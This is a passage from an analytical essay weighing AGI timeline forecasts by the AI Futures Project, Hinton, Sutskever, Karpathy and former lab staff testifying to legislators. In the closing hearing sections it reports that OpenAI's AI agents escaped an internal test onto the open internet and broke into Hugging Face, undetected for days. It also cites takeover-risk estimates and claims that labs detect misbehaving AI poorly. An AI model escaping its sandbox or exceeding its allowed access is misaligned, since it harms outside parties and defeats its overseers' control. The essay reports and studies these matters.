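When run backwards, the speed-up calculation implied that AI research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. titotal also found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, not the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. A graph that Alexander had described as *AI 2027*'s prediction did not come from the model.

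Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal and paid a $500 bounty. They apologised for the graph and agreed they should have explained how they adjusted the RE-Bench dates. However, they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They thought it better to guess at an important factor than to leave it out for lack of data, and they called their model the "least bad" one available. Lifland added that even without the accelerating curve, their other assumptions gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

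*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes titotal's checks but argues that some of them demand too close a match with past data. That seems right, since a forecast of something new has to go beyond the data somewhere. But the authors' defence supports a weaker claim than many readers took from the charts and code. In the discussion that followed, one reader pointed out that fitting curves to smart people's intuitions provides a different kind of evidence from simply extrapolating a trend. Lifland replied that he had tried not to tune the numbers to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent.

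None of this showed that 2027 was impossible. titotal drew six curves that "arguably" fitted the data and endorsed none of them. The curves' forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never, with most falling within ten years.

### The new model of December 2025

By July 2025 Lifland's median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. In December the group replaced the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the new one, the three-stage AI Futures Model.

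The first stage forecasts when the AC will arrive. It still extrapolates METR's time horizons to a threshold that the forecaster chooses, but it also accounts for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's contribution to research. The group runs the model many times with different values to get a range of dates.

The second stage runs from the AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). It depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. An AC lets a lab set up experiments much faster, but the lab still has a limited number of chips to run them on, so its choice of experiments matters more and more.

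The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. As AI's research taste improves, it learns more from each experiment, but new ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more chips. With Lifland's median settings, taste improves too slowly for this, and each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if nothing else improved. In 38% of simulations, however, the doublings get faster.

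The new model put full coding automation about 3 to 5 years later than the old one. With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon method had given January 2027 on the accelerating curve and September 2028 on the steady one. The new model gave December 2031. The authors break down the larger gap, of five years, roughly as follows:

| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before full automation | 2 years |
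| Slower growth in the lab's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Counting chips for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |
| New estimates of other numbers, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |

Only about seven months of the delay came from AI's measured time horizons growing more slowly than the authors had expected. Much of the rest came from correcting mistakes. In the old model, software progress never got harder, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would speed it up along the way. titotal had criticised the same part of the model in June, on different grounds. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied at the time that they had not looked closely at that section and that the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable.

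Kokotajlo's own settings gave 2029 for the AC, and he added a year for caution. This clashed with his intuition that the AC could not be more than five years away, but he wrote that his intuitions were probably wrong and that he was mostly going with the model. He also mentioned "private info" that pushed him towards somewhat shorter timelines. He did not say what it was, so readers cannot judge it. He had left OpenAI the year before, so it presumably came from people he knew.

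### The revisions of 2026

The table lists the main revisions by milestone.

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians of 2027 and 2028 from the model's two methods; Lifland's own median 2030 |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation | 3–5 years later than in the earlier model, mostly because of modelling changes |
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo's median 2030, Lifland's mid-2032 |
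| December 2025 | SAR | Kokotajlo's median 2031 |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Medians move about 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | AC | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
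| 10 November 2026 | SAR | All the authors think it will likely arrive in 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028, on the same condition |

In December Kokotajlo had expected progress to slow within a year or two, and wrote that he would shorten his timelines if it did not. By April progress had not slowed. METR had revised its test, and *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

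The AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, that change alone would bring the AC forward by about six months. Lowering the threshold was a reasonable response to a capable model, but another forecaster could have judged that it should stay at three years.

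By August the group was less satisfied with time horizons because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an AC. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate when an AC would arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates "coding uplift", or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

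A simple version of the uplift method uses three estimates. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers at the labs twice as fast, an improvement of 1 over working unaided. He thought an AC would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, an improvement of 19, and that the improvement was doubling every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028 for an AC.

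The starting point is the weakest of these numbers. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a METR study, as a rough lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027. The survey comes from inside a lab, but it records employees' beliefs about their own productivity, which Kokotajlo thought they probably overestimated.

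His overall median was earlier than May 2028 because the full model also lets AI speed up its own development. He was struck that time horizons, revenue and uplift all "gave basically the same answer". He also compared events with the scenario itself. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate later raised to about 75%. The agreement between the three methods is only somewhat reassuring, because Kokotajlo chose the numbers for all of them and ran them through the same underlying model. In a footnote, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* accepts that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

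The August update also clarified that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Earlier forecasts had been ambiguous about this.

### The November 2026 forecast

On 10 November the group shortened its timelines again, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues estimated from it that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The estimate put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, although the scenario had seemed too fast on most others.

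The authors then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on a general capabilities index adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
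| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone can feed an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

The straight-line method gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The index method gives July if AI provided no meaningful speed-up a year earlier, and December if the staff reports are accurate. The first three methods don't count further acceleration from automation, so they could be too slow. But the authors warn that staff may overstate how much AI helps them.

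Most of the methods point to 2027, but several depend on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so an error in either could move a number of the dates together. METR would also not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up was rough. At the bottom of that range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would fit the model much better.

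The February 2027 date needs the most caution. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of simulations reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, so the date comes from a small and unusual group. If the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, those simulations may be wrong too. When the authors also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast became slower. They looked into why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusions.

 

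Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from SAR to TED-AI, because AI may need data from other fields that AI research cannot supply. Tadepalli also thinks that Anthropic's progress probably came partly from more computing power for experiments. METR's finding about training computation does not rule this out, because experiments are a separate use of chips. The first objection weakens only the TED-AI forecast, while the second also weakens the SAR forecast.

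Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times as long as those the two companies found in real work. This counts heavily against using time horizons to predict when an AC will arrive, as the group did in December and April. The November forecast relies on them much less. But if AI can reliably handle only fairly short pieces of a lab's real work, it is still far from being able to replace the researchers.

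Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Responsive forecasters or an unreliable model?

After the December revision, a reader told the AI Futures Project that a move from 2027 to 2031 was large enough to reduce trust in the group. Kokotajlo had told another commenter that his own shift was more like 2027 to 2029. The reader's criticism still had merit, because most of the December revision came from fixing the model rather than from new developments in the world.

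The April revision looks better because Kokotajlo had written down in December what would change his mind, and he revised his forecast when that happened. The direction of the change followed from what he had written, though its size depended partly on his new threshold for the AC.

In the November revision, the group responded quickly to important new evidence, which also showed that its model had been too confident. A single miss doesn't prove much, since an event correctly given a 4% chance still happens one time in 25. But this forecast was only three months ahead and concerned the quantity at the centre of the model.

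Changes in the median can also look more dramatic than they are. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the AC would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070. With so much uncertainty, a median can move by a year or two without contradicting the previous forecast.

The order of the changes is more worrying, because revisions in the same direction followed one another. If forecasters fully account for the evidence each time, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. The AI Futures Project's record shows Kokotajlo's median for AGI moving from 2027 in January 2025 to 2028, then to the end of 2029, and then to December 2030 in January 2026. Every major revision after that shortened his timelines. Runs like these suggest that he changes his mind too little at a time, although there are too few revisions to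 be sure. Mowshowitz had a similar complaint about the reaction to METR's study, much of which looked to him like "people fixing their failure to update previously".

The model is therefore more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for predicting a year. Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from 2030 to November 2027 in less than eight months, so any of these dates could be off by at least two or three years. The November forecast is a good reason to take SAR in 2027 seriously, but "likely" seems too strong for a conclusion that depends so heavily on one study of one company.

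Kokotajlo's own judgement has so far held up better than the model he deferred to. In December 2025 his intuition was that events would follow *AI 2027* with a delay of a year or two, but he set his median later because of the model. Eleven months later he again expected SAR in 2027.

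## Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy: wider or later dates

Three former insiders, Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, have given wide ranges for AGI or dates later than 2027. They are much more eminent as researchers than Kokotajlo or Aschenbrenner. Sutskever was Hinton's student at the University of Toronto, where Karpathy first learned about neural networks, and Sutskever and Karpathy were founding members of OpenAI. Sutskever later co-led the OpenAI team that Aschenbrenner joined.

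### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million, and left in May 2023 at 75. According to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, he gave up his post as a vice president and engineering fellow so he could voice his worries about AI. He was not accusing Google of anything, and Fortune (2023) quotes him describing the company as a "proper steward" of the technology.

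Hinton had long thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, but he shortened his estimate to 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者* (立平坐看云起, 2026), a profile on a Chinese news site, dates the change to early 2023. Hinton had always believed that brains were better than machines, but he came to suspect that digital intelligence was already better and just hadn't reached the brain's scale.

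Hinton gave interviewers two reasons. One is that identical copies of a neural network can share what they learn. The network stores its knowledge as numbers, which are the strengths of its connections. A lab can run a thousand copies on different pieces of text, work out how each copy's numbers should change, and apply the average change to all of them. Every copy then benefits from text that only one of them processed. Brains can't do this because no two are wired the same way, so the strength of a connection in one person's brain would be useless in another's. People have to explain things in words, which is far slower.

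Hinton also noted that GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person, in far fewer connections. By his count, a brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model has at most about a trillion. He inferred that the procedure for training networks might be a better way of learning than whatever the brain does.

Neither argument depends on secret information from Google. Labs had trained networks on many processors for years, and anyone could roughly compare connection counts. The new evidence was how well the models performed. 立平坐看云起 describes Hinton's shock that systems such as GPT-4 could reason through several steps and explain jokes, and anyone could pay to use GPT-4. The profile adds that Sutskever's work had given Hinton an earlier and more direct sense of how fast the field was moving. If Hinton did draw on private knowledge, some of it may have come through Sutskever,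 a former student who worked at a rival company.

The arguments suggest that digital networks could overtake brains, but they include no rate of progress, so "5 to 20 years" is a judgement rather than a calculation. The advantage of sharing knowledge is also mostly limited to training. Once a company releases a model, its copies don't normally learn from the work they do, so they have no new experience to pool.

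Comparing connections leaves out how much text each learner needs. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would get through about 160 million words in 15 years. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as much. The model looks like the better learner per connection but a much worse one per word.

### Hinton's dates since 2023

Hinton has sounded more urgent in 2026, but most of his statements have not been AGI forecasts. In June, TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reported that he expects AI to surpass human intelligence within his lifetime. He was 78, so this fits within the range he gave in 2023.

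In October Hinton spoke of much shorter periods. Huxiu's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026) summarises an interview in which he said that perhaps one or two years remained to prepare regulation and safety measures, because models were improving so fast and AI was starting to help build its successors. A week later he told the Guardian that "we only have a couple of years to adapt". These deadlines for preparation imply that he thinks something very powerful could exist by about 2028, which was already the near end of his range.

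Some of his recent evidence comes from his own use of AI. Huxiu describes him discussing a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed an experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes. The same work would once have taken him about a week. He still relied on his own experience to choose the problem and interpret the results.

A three-year figure that has also become attached to Hinton's name comes from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings. The two appeared at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports under a headline about a "three-year alarm bell" that Christiano saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano was describing the risk of a disaster, not giving a date for AGI, although a takeover would presumably require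 very capable AI. Field paraphrases Hinton as saying that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, which could be a new revision or a description of the one he made in 2023.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in September that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. This is a fair defence of his 10–20% estimate that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades. It works less well for his forecast of "5 to 20 years", which is a specific prediction, even though its range is too wide for anyone to prove it wrong before 2043.

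### Sutskever: models learn worse than people

Sutskever starts from the amount of data that models need and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about learning. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and was running his own AI company when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*). Patel asked when a system would be able to learn as well as a human and, as a result, become superhuman. Sutskever said "like 5 to 20" years, or between late 2030 and 2045.

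He was puzzled that models did very well on hard tests but had far less economic impact than their scores suggested. They also made strange mistakes. A model might fix a bug by introducing a second one, then fix the second by bringing back the first, and keep alternating.

Sutskever's explanation is that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they carry over less of what they learn to new situations. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first, only more so. Labs collect every competition problem they can find, generate more and train on all of them. He suspects researchers also design training tasks with the public tests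 in mind, without quite meaning to, so scores improve more than the underlying ability.

Sutskever concludes that people have a better general method of learning, and that its existence proves such a method is possible. He points out that people reliably learn mathematics and programming from few examples, though both are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He largely accepts that evolution explains why people learn to see and move so quickly, since these abilities mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years.

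This is why his range is so wide. Aschenbrenner could extend a trend in computing power, but no trend shows when researchers will find a missing idea. Sutskever expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and doubts that training runs 100 times larger would transform everything. He also thinks the missing idea may not need enormous computers. Researchers built AlexNet, the network that started the modern boom in 2012, on two graphics chips. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. The discovery could therefore come fairly soon or take decades. It could be harder still if each neuron in the brain does more computation than people assume, which he considers possible.

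It is unclear how much of this is inside knowledge. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, so few people can have seen more of its research. But he had left 18 months before the interview, and when he described what the labs were doing, he cited what he had heard and "what people say on Twitter". He also said he had many opinions about the missing principle that he could not discuss freely. Like Kokotajlo's "private info", these may be important, but listeners cannot assess them. Sutskever's company was pursuing its own approach to generalisation, so he had a commercial reason to think that the bigger labs' methods would stall.

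His argument is a good explanation of why high test scores had not made AI models good employees, but a weaker reason to expect a long wait, because a lab may not need AI that learns like a person. Patel suggested in the interview that companies could keep adding training tasks until they covered the work they cared about. A model trained this way on AI research alone might become good enough at it to help find the missing principle. Sutskever didn't really answer this, and most of his disagreement with the AI Futures Project depends on it.

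Events since the interview have not supported Sutskever's prediction of a stall. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic covers almost exactly the following year. Sutskever expected more improvement before progress petered out and gave no date for the slowdown, so one fast year doesn't refute him. But it is a reason to be less confident in his view now than in 2025.

### Karpathy: a decade of agents

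Karpathy helped found OpenAI, left to run AI at Tesla, and returned to OpenAI for a year, until February 2024. He spoke to Patel in October 2025, a month before Sutskever did. Roytburg (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that the interview "sent shockwaves through the tech world".

Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, published the interview under the title "AGI is still a decade away", but Karpathy's main claim was about agents. People in the industry had called 2025 the year of agents, and he thought "the decade of agents" would be more accurate. As Willison (2025) pointed out in *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy was using a demanding definition, in which an agent is like an employee or intern whom a company would hire. Many programmers use "agent" for any model that can take a series of actions with tools, and agents of that kind already existed.

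He said that nobody would give an intern's work to the agents of 2025 because they weren't intelligent enough and still had some of the handicaps on Aschenbrenner's list, such as poor computer use and no long-term memory. He explained the memory problem by comparing a model to a person who never sleeps. People build up a record of what happens during the day, and he thinks sleep somehow turns part of it into lasting knowledge. A model can use the information in its context very well, but has no comparable way to make it permanent.

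Patel said that Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version stores about 0.07 bits for each token it trains on, but holds about 320 kilobytes for each token it reads in a conversation, or 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the first to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the second to working memory. An employee needs a way to move information from one to the other.

When Patel asked why this should take ten years and not one or 50, Karpathy said he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail. The problems seemed to him solvable but difficult, and he said "it just feels like a decade to me".

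Part of that experience came from OpenAI, where Karpathy worked in its early years on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. Researchers had to spend years building language models before they could train useful agents on top of them. He concluded that the field tends to pursue the complete system too early. This is a good reason for caution about short timelines, but it doesn't show how many steps remain.

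Karpathy's most specific evidence came from building nanochat, a small, complete version of a ChatGPT-like system in about 8,000 lines of code, which he had just finished. Coding agents were little help. For example, he had written his own routine for synchronizing eight chips, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard tool. They helped with routine code and with a programming language he didn't know well, but they were "not very good at code that has never been written before". AI research consists largely of such code, so he doubted that AI would soon speed up its own development. He told Patel that this was why his timelines were longer.

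That part of his case was soon out of date. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that in November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents. By December the proportions had reversed. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

In May 2026 he joined Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he would help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its core knowledge. Seven months earlier he had thought models were bad at this kind of work, so the October interview is now poor evidence of what he believes about automating AI research. But the move doesn't show that he has abandoned his ten-year forecast. His new job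 doesn't require AGI to be close, and neither his change of practice nor his comment in February was a forecast. His points about memory and learning on the job could also still hold. Any new forecast from him would draw on unreleased models and come from an employee of a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress.

### Comparing the forecasts

The three men were not dating the same thing:

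| Forecaster | When | What would exist | Forecast | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | May 2023 | Digital intelligence that surpasses people's | 5–20 years | 2028–2043 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | An agent that could do an employee's or intern's work | About 10 years | About 2035 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person | 5–20 years | 2030–2045 |

Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, which he says was OpenAI's original definition. He complains that people now leave out physical work, and he guesses that the rest is only 10–20% of the economy. His ten-year forecast is for AI that can work like an intern, which falls well short of even the reduced definition. Taken literally, it therefore puts AGI more than a decade away, despite the title of the interview.

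Karpathy also stresses the difference between a task and a job. Hinton once predicted that AI would replace radiologists, but Karpathy points out that their numbers have grown even though computers have become very good at reading images. Radiologists also deal with patients and colleagues, and do a lot of messy work around the image. A forecast can therefore be roughly right about when AI will match people at a skill and still be badly wrong about the occupation.

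Sutskever is forecasting a different milestone, a system that learns as people do. He says that a human is not an AGI, because any one person lacks most skills and picks them up as needed. The system he forecasts would resemble a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. At first it would fail OpenAI's test of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A model trained in advance on every occupation might pass that test without learning as people do. So Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and Sutskever's forecast of 2030 or later could, in principle, both be right.

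Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Kokotajlo expects current methods to lead to superintelligence in 2027, and Sutskever expected them to stall. Their probabilities are harder to compare, because Sutskever didn't say how likely he thought it was that the answer would fall outside his range. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) shows how much such probabilities can matter. Kokotajlo's opponent in that debate, the researcher Ege Erdil, has a median of 2040 for full automation, but he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought this was not a huge difference.

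Karpathy, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Sutskever all left OpenAI between February and May 2024, yet their forecasts differ widely. They had held different jobs, and Sutskever, the chief scientist, had presumably seen far more than Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy. If OpenAI's secrets in early 2024 had made the date of AGI clear, the four forecasts should have been closer together, and Sutskever should not have given the latest range. Their disagreement suggests that their dates depend mainly on which obstacle each considers most serious. It doesn't show what most of their colleagues thought, because the four are not a random sample of OpenAI's staff.

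Since then, events have mostly favoured the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts' forecasts over the previous 18 months had been too slow, and both of Patel's interviews fall within that period. Hinton and Karpathy changed their minds after using or watching AI that was already on sale. A senator could have tried the same products, but without decades of experience to help judge their significance.

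## What former staff told lawmakers

Former insiders discussed AGI or the automation of AI research at two Senate hearings, in September 2024 and September 2026, and before the New York City Council in October 2026. Witnesses at legislative hearings have less choice about which questions to answer than forecasters do in essays or podcasts. They also speak for the public record and can face prosecution for lying.

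### A forecast and a report

Toner and Saunders were the first two of four witnesses to testify under oath at Senator Blumenthal's 2024 hearing. Both mentioned AGI within three years, but that does not mean they made the same forecast.

Saunders was giving his own forecast, based on OpenAI's definition of AGI. The forecast's three-year window closes in September 2027. Part of his evidence came from his own experience. In high school he had trained for years for the programming contest in which OpenAI's o1 model reached gold-medal standard, and the model did better than he had. The result is impressive, but contest problems are short and have clear right answers, unlike much of a programmer's job. He didn't list the "significant gaps" he admitted to, so nobody can check how many have closed since.

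Toner reported that many lab staff believed AGI was 10 or 20 years away, and that some believed it was one to three years away. She named seven companies trying to build it, including Meta, Amazon and xAI. She drew on her time on OpenAI's board and her contacts with researchers and leaders across the industry. Because she was describing other people's beliefs, her report could be accurate even if AGI never arrives. A survey of lab staff in 2024 could have tested it immediately, but testing Saunders's forecast requires waiting.

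The two claims may also not be separate evidence, because Saunders worked at OpenAI while Toner sat on its board and he could be one of the people whose views she described. Toner herself gave a reason to be cautious about the dates she reported. She said there was no agreed scientific way to measure how fast AI was approaching AGI, and that experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect.

At least one press account, TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*, blurred the difference by reporting that Toner testified that AGI is a goal "many AI companies think they could reach soon". She was talking about individual employees, and most of the dates she gave were a decade or more away.

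### Saunders's answer to the last question

Saunders's written statement gives no probability. In the last minutes of the hearing, Blumenthal said he wouldn't ask "the 64 billion question" of when AI would be as smart as people, then invited anyone who wished to answer it. In Hendrix's transcript, Saunders replies that he had put the chance of a potentially catastrophic system within roughly three years at 10% or more. He added that a lot of people inside OpenAI talked about similar things, and that it would probably take longer.

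This is much more informative than "plausible". If he thought such a system would probably take longer than three years, he put the chance of one within three years somewhere between 10% and 50%.

However, Blumenthal had asked about human-level AI, and Saunders answered about dangerous AI, which could come sooner. Earlier in the hearing, he had given as examples a model that helps novices make biological weapons and one that carries out unprecedented cyberattacks. A model could do either without being able to do most jobs. It is also unclear when his three years began. He spoke in the past tense and went straight on to explain why he could not keep working at OpenAI, so he may have been recalling what he thought before he resigned in February 2024.

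No senator asked him how he had arrived at three years or how many colleagues he meant by "a lot", and Blumenthal closed the hearing a few minutes later.

### Did the date matter?

The other two witnesses gave no date. Harris, who had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, told Blumenthal that the answer "might not be that important for you". He had been to conferences full of researchers trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity and, as a sociologist, had found it hard to decide what he thought. But he found that they wanted the same policies he did, including licensing, legal liability and ways to identify AI-generated content.

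Mitchell questioned the goal of building AGI. She told the senators that she didn't know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system, and that pursuing AGI might be "inherently problematic" if nobody specified which tasks the systems should do. In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) called "general purpose" a myth. She argued that a model learns whatever tasks are in its training data, and that people who call it general aren't saying which tasks those are. She preferred that developers build models for particular tasks, because they could test and control them better.

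Mitchell's objection is strong against loose definitions such as Toner's, AI that is "roughly as smart as a human", but weaker against a milestone like the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which specifies the task. She and Harris doubted that senators needed to settle whether Saunders's three-year figure was right, though neither said it was wrong. Mitchell wrote that the solutions to current harms and to long-term existential risk were "largely the same".

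Harris's point holds for some policies. Outside audits and whistleblower protection, both of which Toner recommended, would be useful whether AGI is three years away or thirty. But the timeline matters more when judging a company's safety work, since a team that needs five years to solve a problem may be too late if AGI is three years away. When Hawley asked Toner whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended "entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were correct, and was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong, as she thought they might well be.

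### Kokotajlo at the Senate in 2026

Two years later Hawley was chairing a different subcommittee, which oversees disaster management. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the subcommittee was investigating how OpenAI had handled a break-in that July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's own AI agents had broken in after reaching the open internet from an internal test.

Kokotajlo testified to senators on 30 September and had published his spoken statement by the time New York's hearing began. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that AI already wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies were starting to train it to do the whole research process. He and his team thought the companies could succeed "any year now". His personal guess was about a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

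Kokotajlo had published the same odds in August for SAR, roughly the same milestone as the one in his testimony. Within six weeks of the hearing, on 10 November, his team concluded that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic, which METR had not yet published when he testified. A senator who had planned around the end of 2028 had 27 months to prepare at the time of the hearing, but less than 14 after the revision. His testimony still gives the older date, with nothing to indicate that he has changed his mind.

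Little in the statement depended on what he had seen at OpenAI, which he left in 2024. To describe the labs in 2026, he quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who had written publicly, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Kokotajlo also asked for a policy that would make his forecast less likely to come true. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested reducing this to, for example, 10%. If the government imposed such a limit and 2028 ended without automated AI research, nobody would know whether his 50% forecast had been reasonable. His proposal is also a counterexample to Harris's view that the date hardly matters, because few people would support such a drastic cut to prepare for something 30 years away.

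### The New York City Council hearing

Five days later, Kokotajlo repeated parts of his testimony to the New York City Council, including that AI companies were fixing problems with "duct tape that will fall off later". Council Speaker Julie Menin had called the hearing to consider a package of AI bills. The hearing was the first in four years to bring together all 51 members.

*It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo testified under subpoena, as did Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June over a contract with the Pentagon. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, testified voluntarily, at Menin's request according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026). The subpoenas don't show that Kokotajlo and Turner were reluctant to testify, and Kokotajlo had been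 making the same case in public for years. The council also subpoenaed Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear under oath (Stan, *'These firms owe it to the public'*, 2026).

The three former insiders mixed forecasts with things they had seen for themselves:

| Witness | Statement | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | On the current path, humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI | Forecast, with no date |
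| Coxon | At the end of his time at Anthropic, he was trying to automate his own work | First-hand fact |
| Coxon | AI was nearly capable of doing that work | Judgement from first-hand experience |
| Coxon | AI writes most of the code at these companies, and people no longer check it very carefully | First-hand for his own workplace, second-hand for others |
| Turner | The chance of an AI takeover is roughly one in three | Forecast, with no date |
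| Turner | He sent Google DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures, and Google signed before two senior policy executives had finished evaluating them | First-hand for what he sent, partly second-hand for what the executives did |
| Kokotajlo | Companies' ability to notice misbehaving AI is poor and will get much worse | Judgement about the present, plus a forecast |
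| Kokotajlo | OpenAI took days to discover what its agents had done | Second-hand, about an incident after he left |

Turner's account of the Pentagon contract is the most detailed, but it doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive. Coxon's description of his own job is much more relevant. He had left Anthropic only a month earlier, and METR later found that progress there had sped up. He could say with authority that the company was trying to automate work like his. It is harder to judge whether AI was "nearly" able to do it, because the last part of a job can take far longer to automate than the rest.

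His remark about unchecked code also fits what Selsam wrote about OpenAI. Together, the two accounts are decent evidence that researchers at two leading labs rely heavily on AI, though a lab can use AI to write most of its code and still need people to direct the research.

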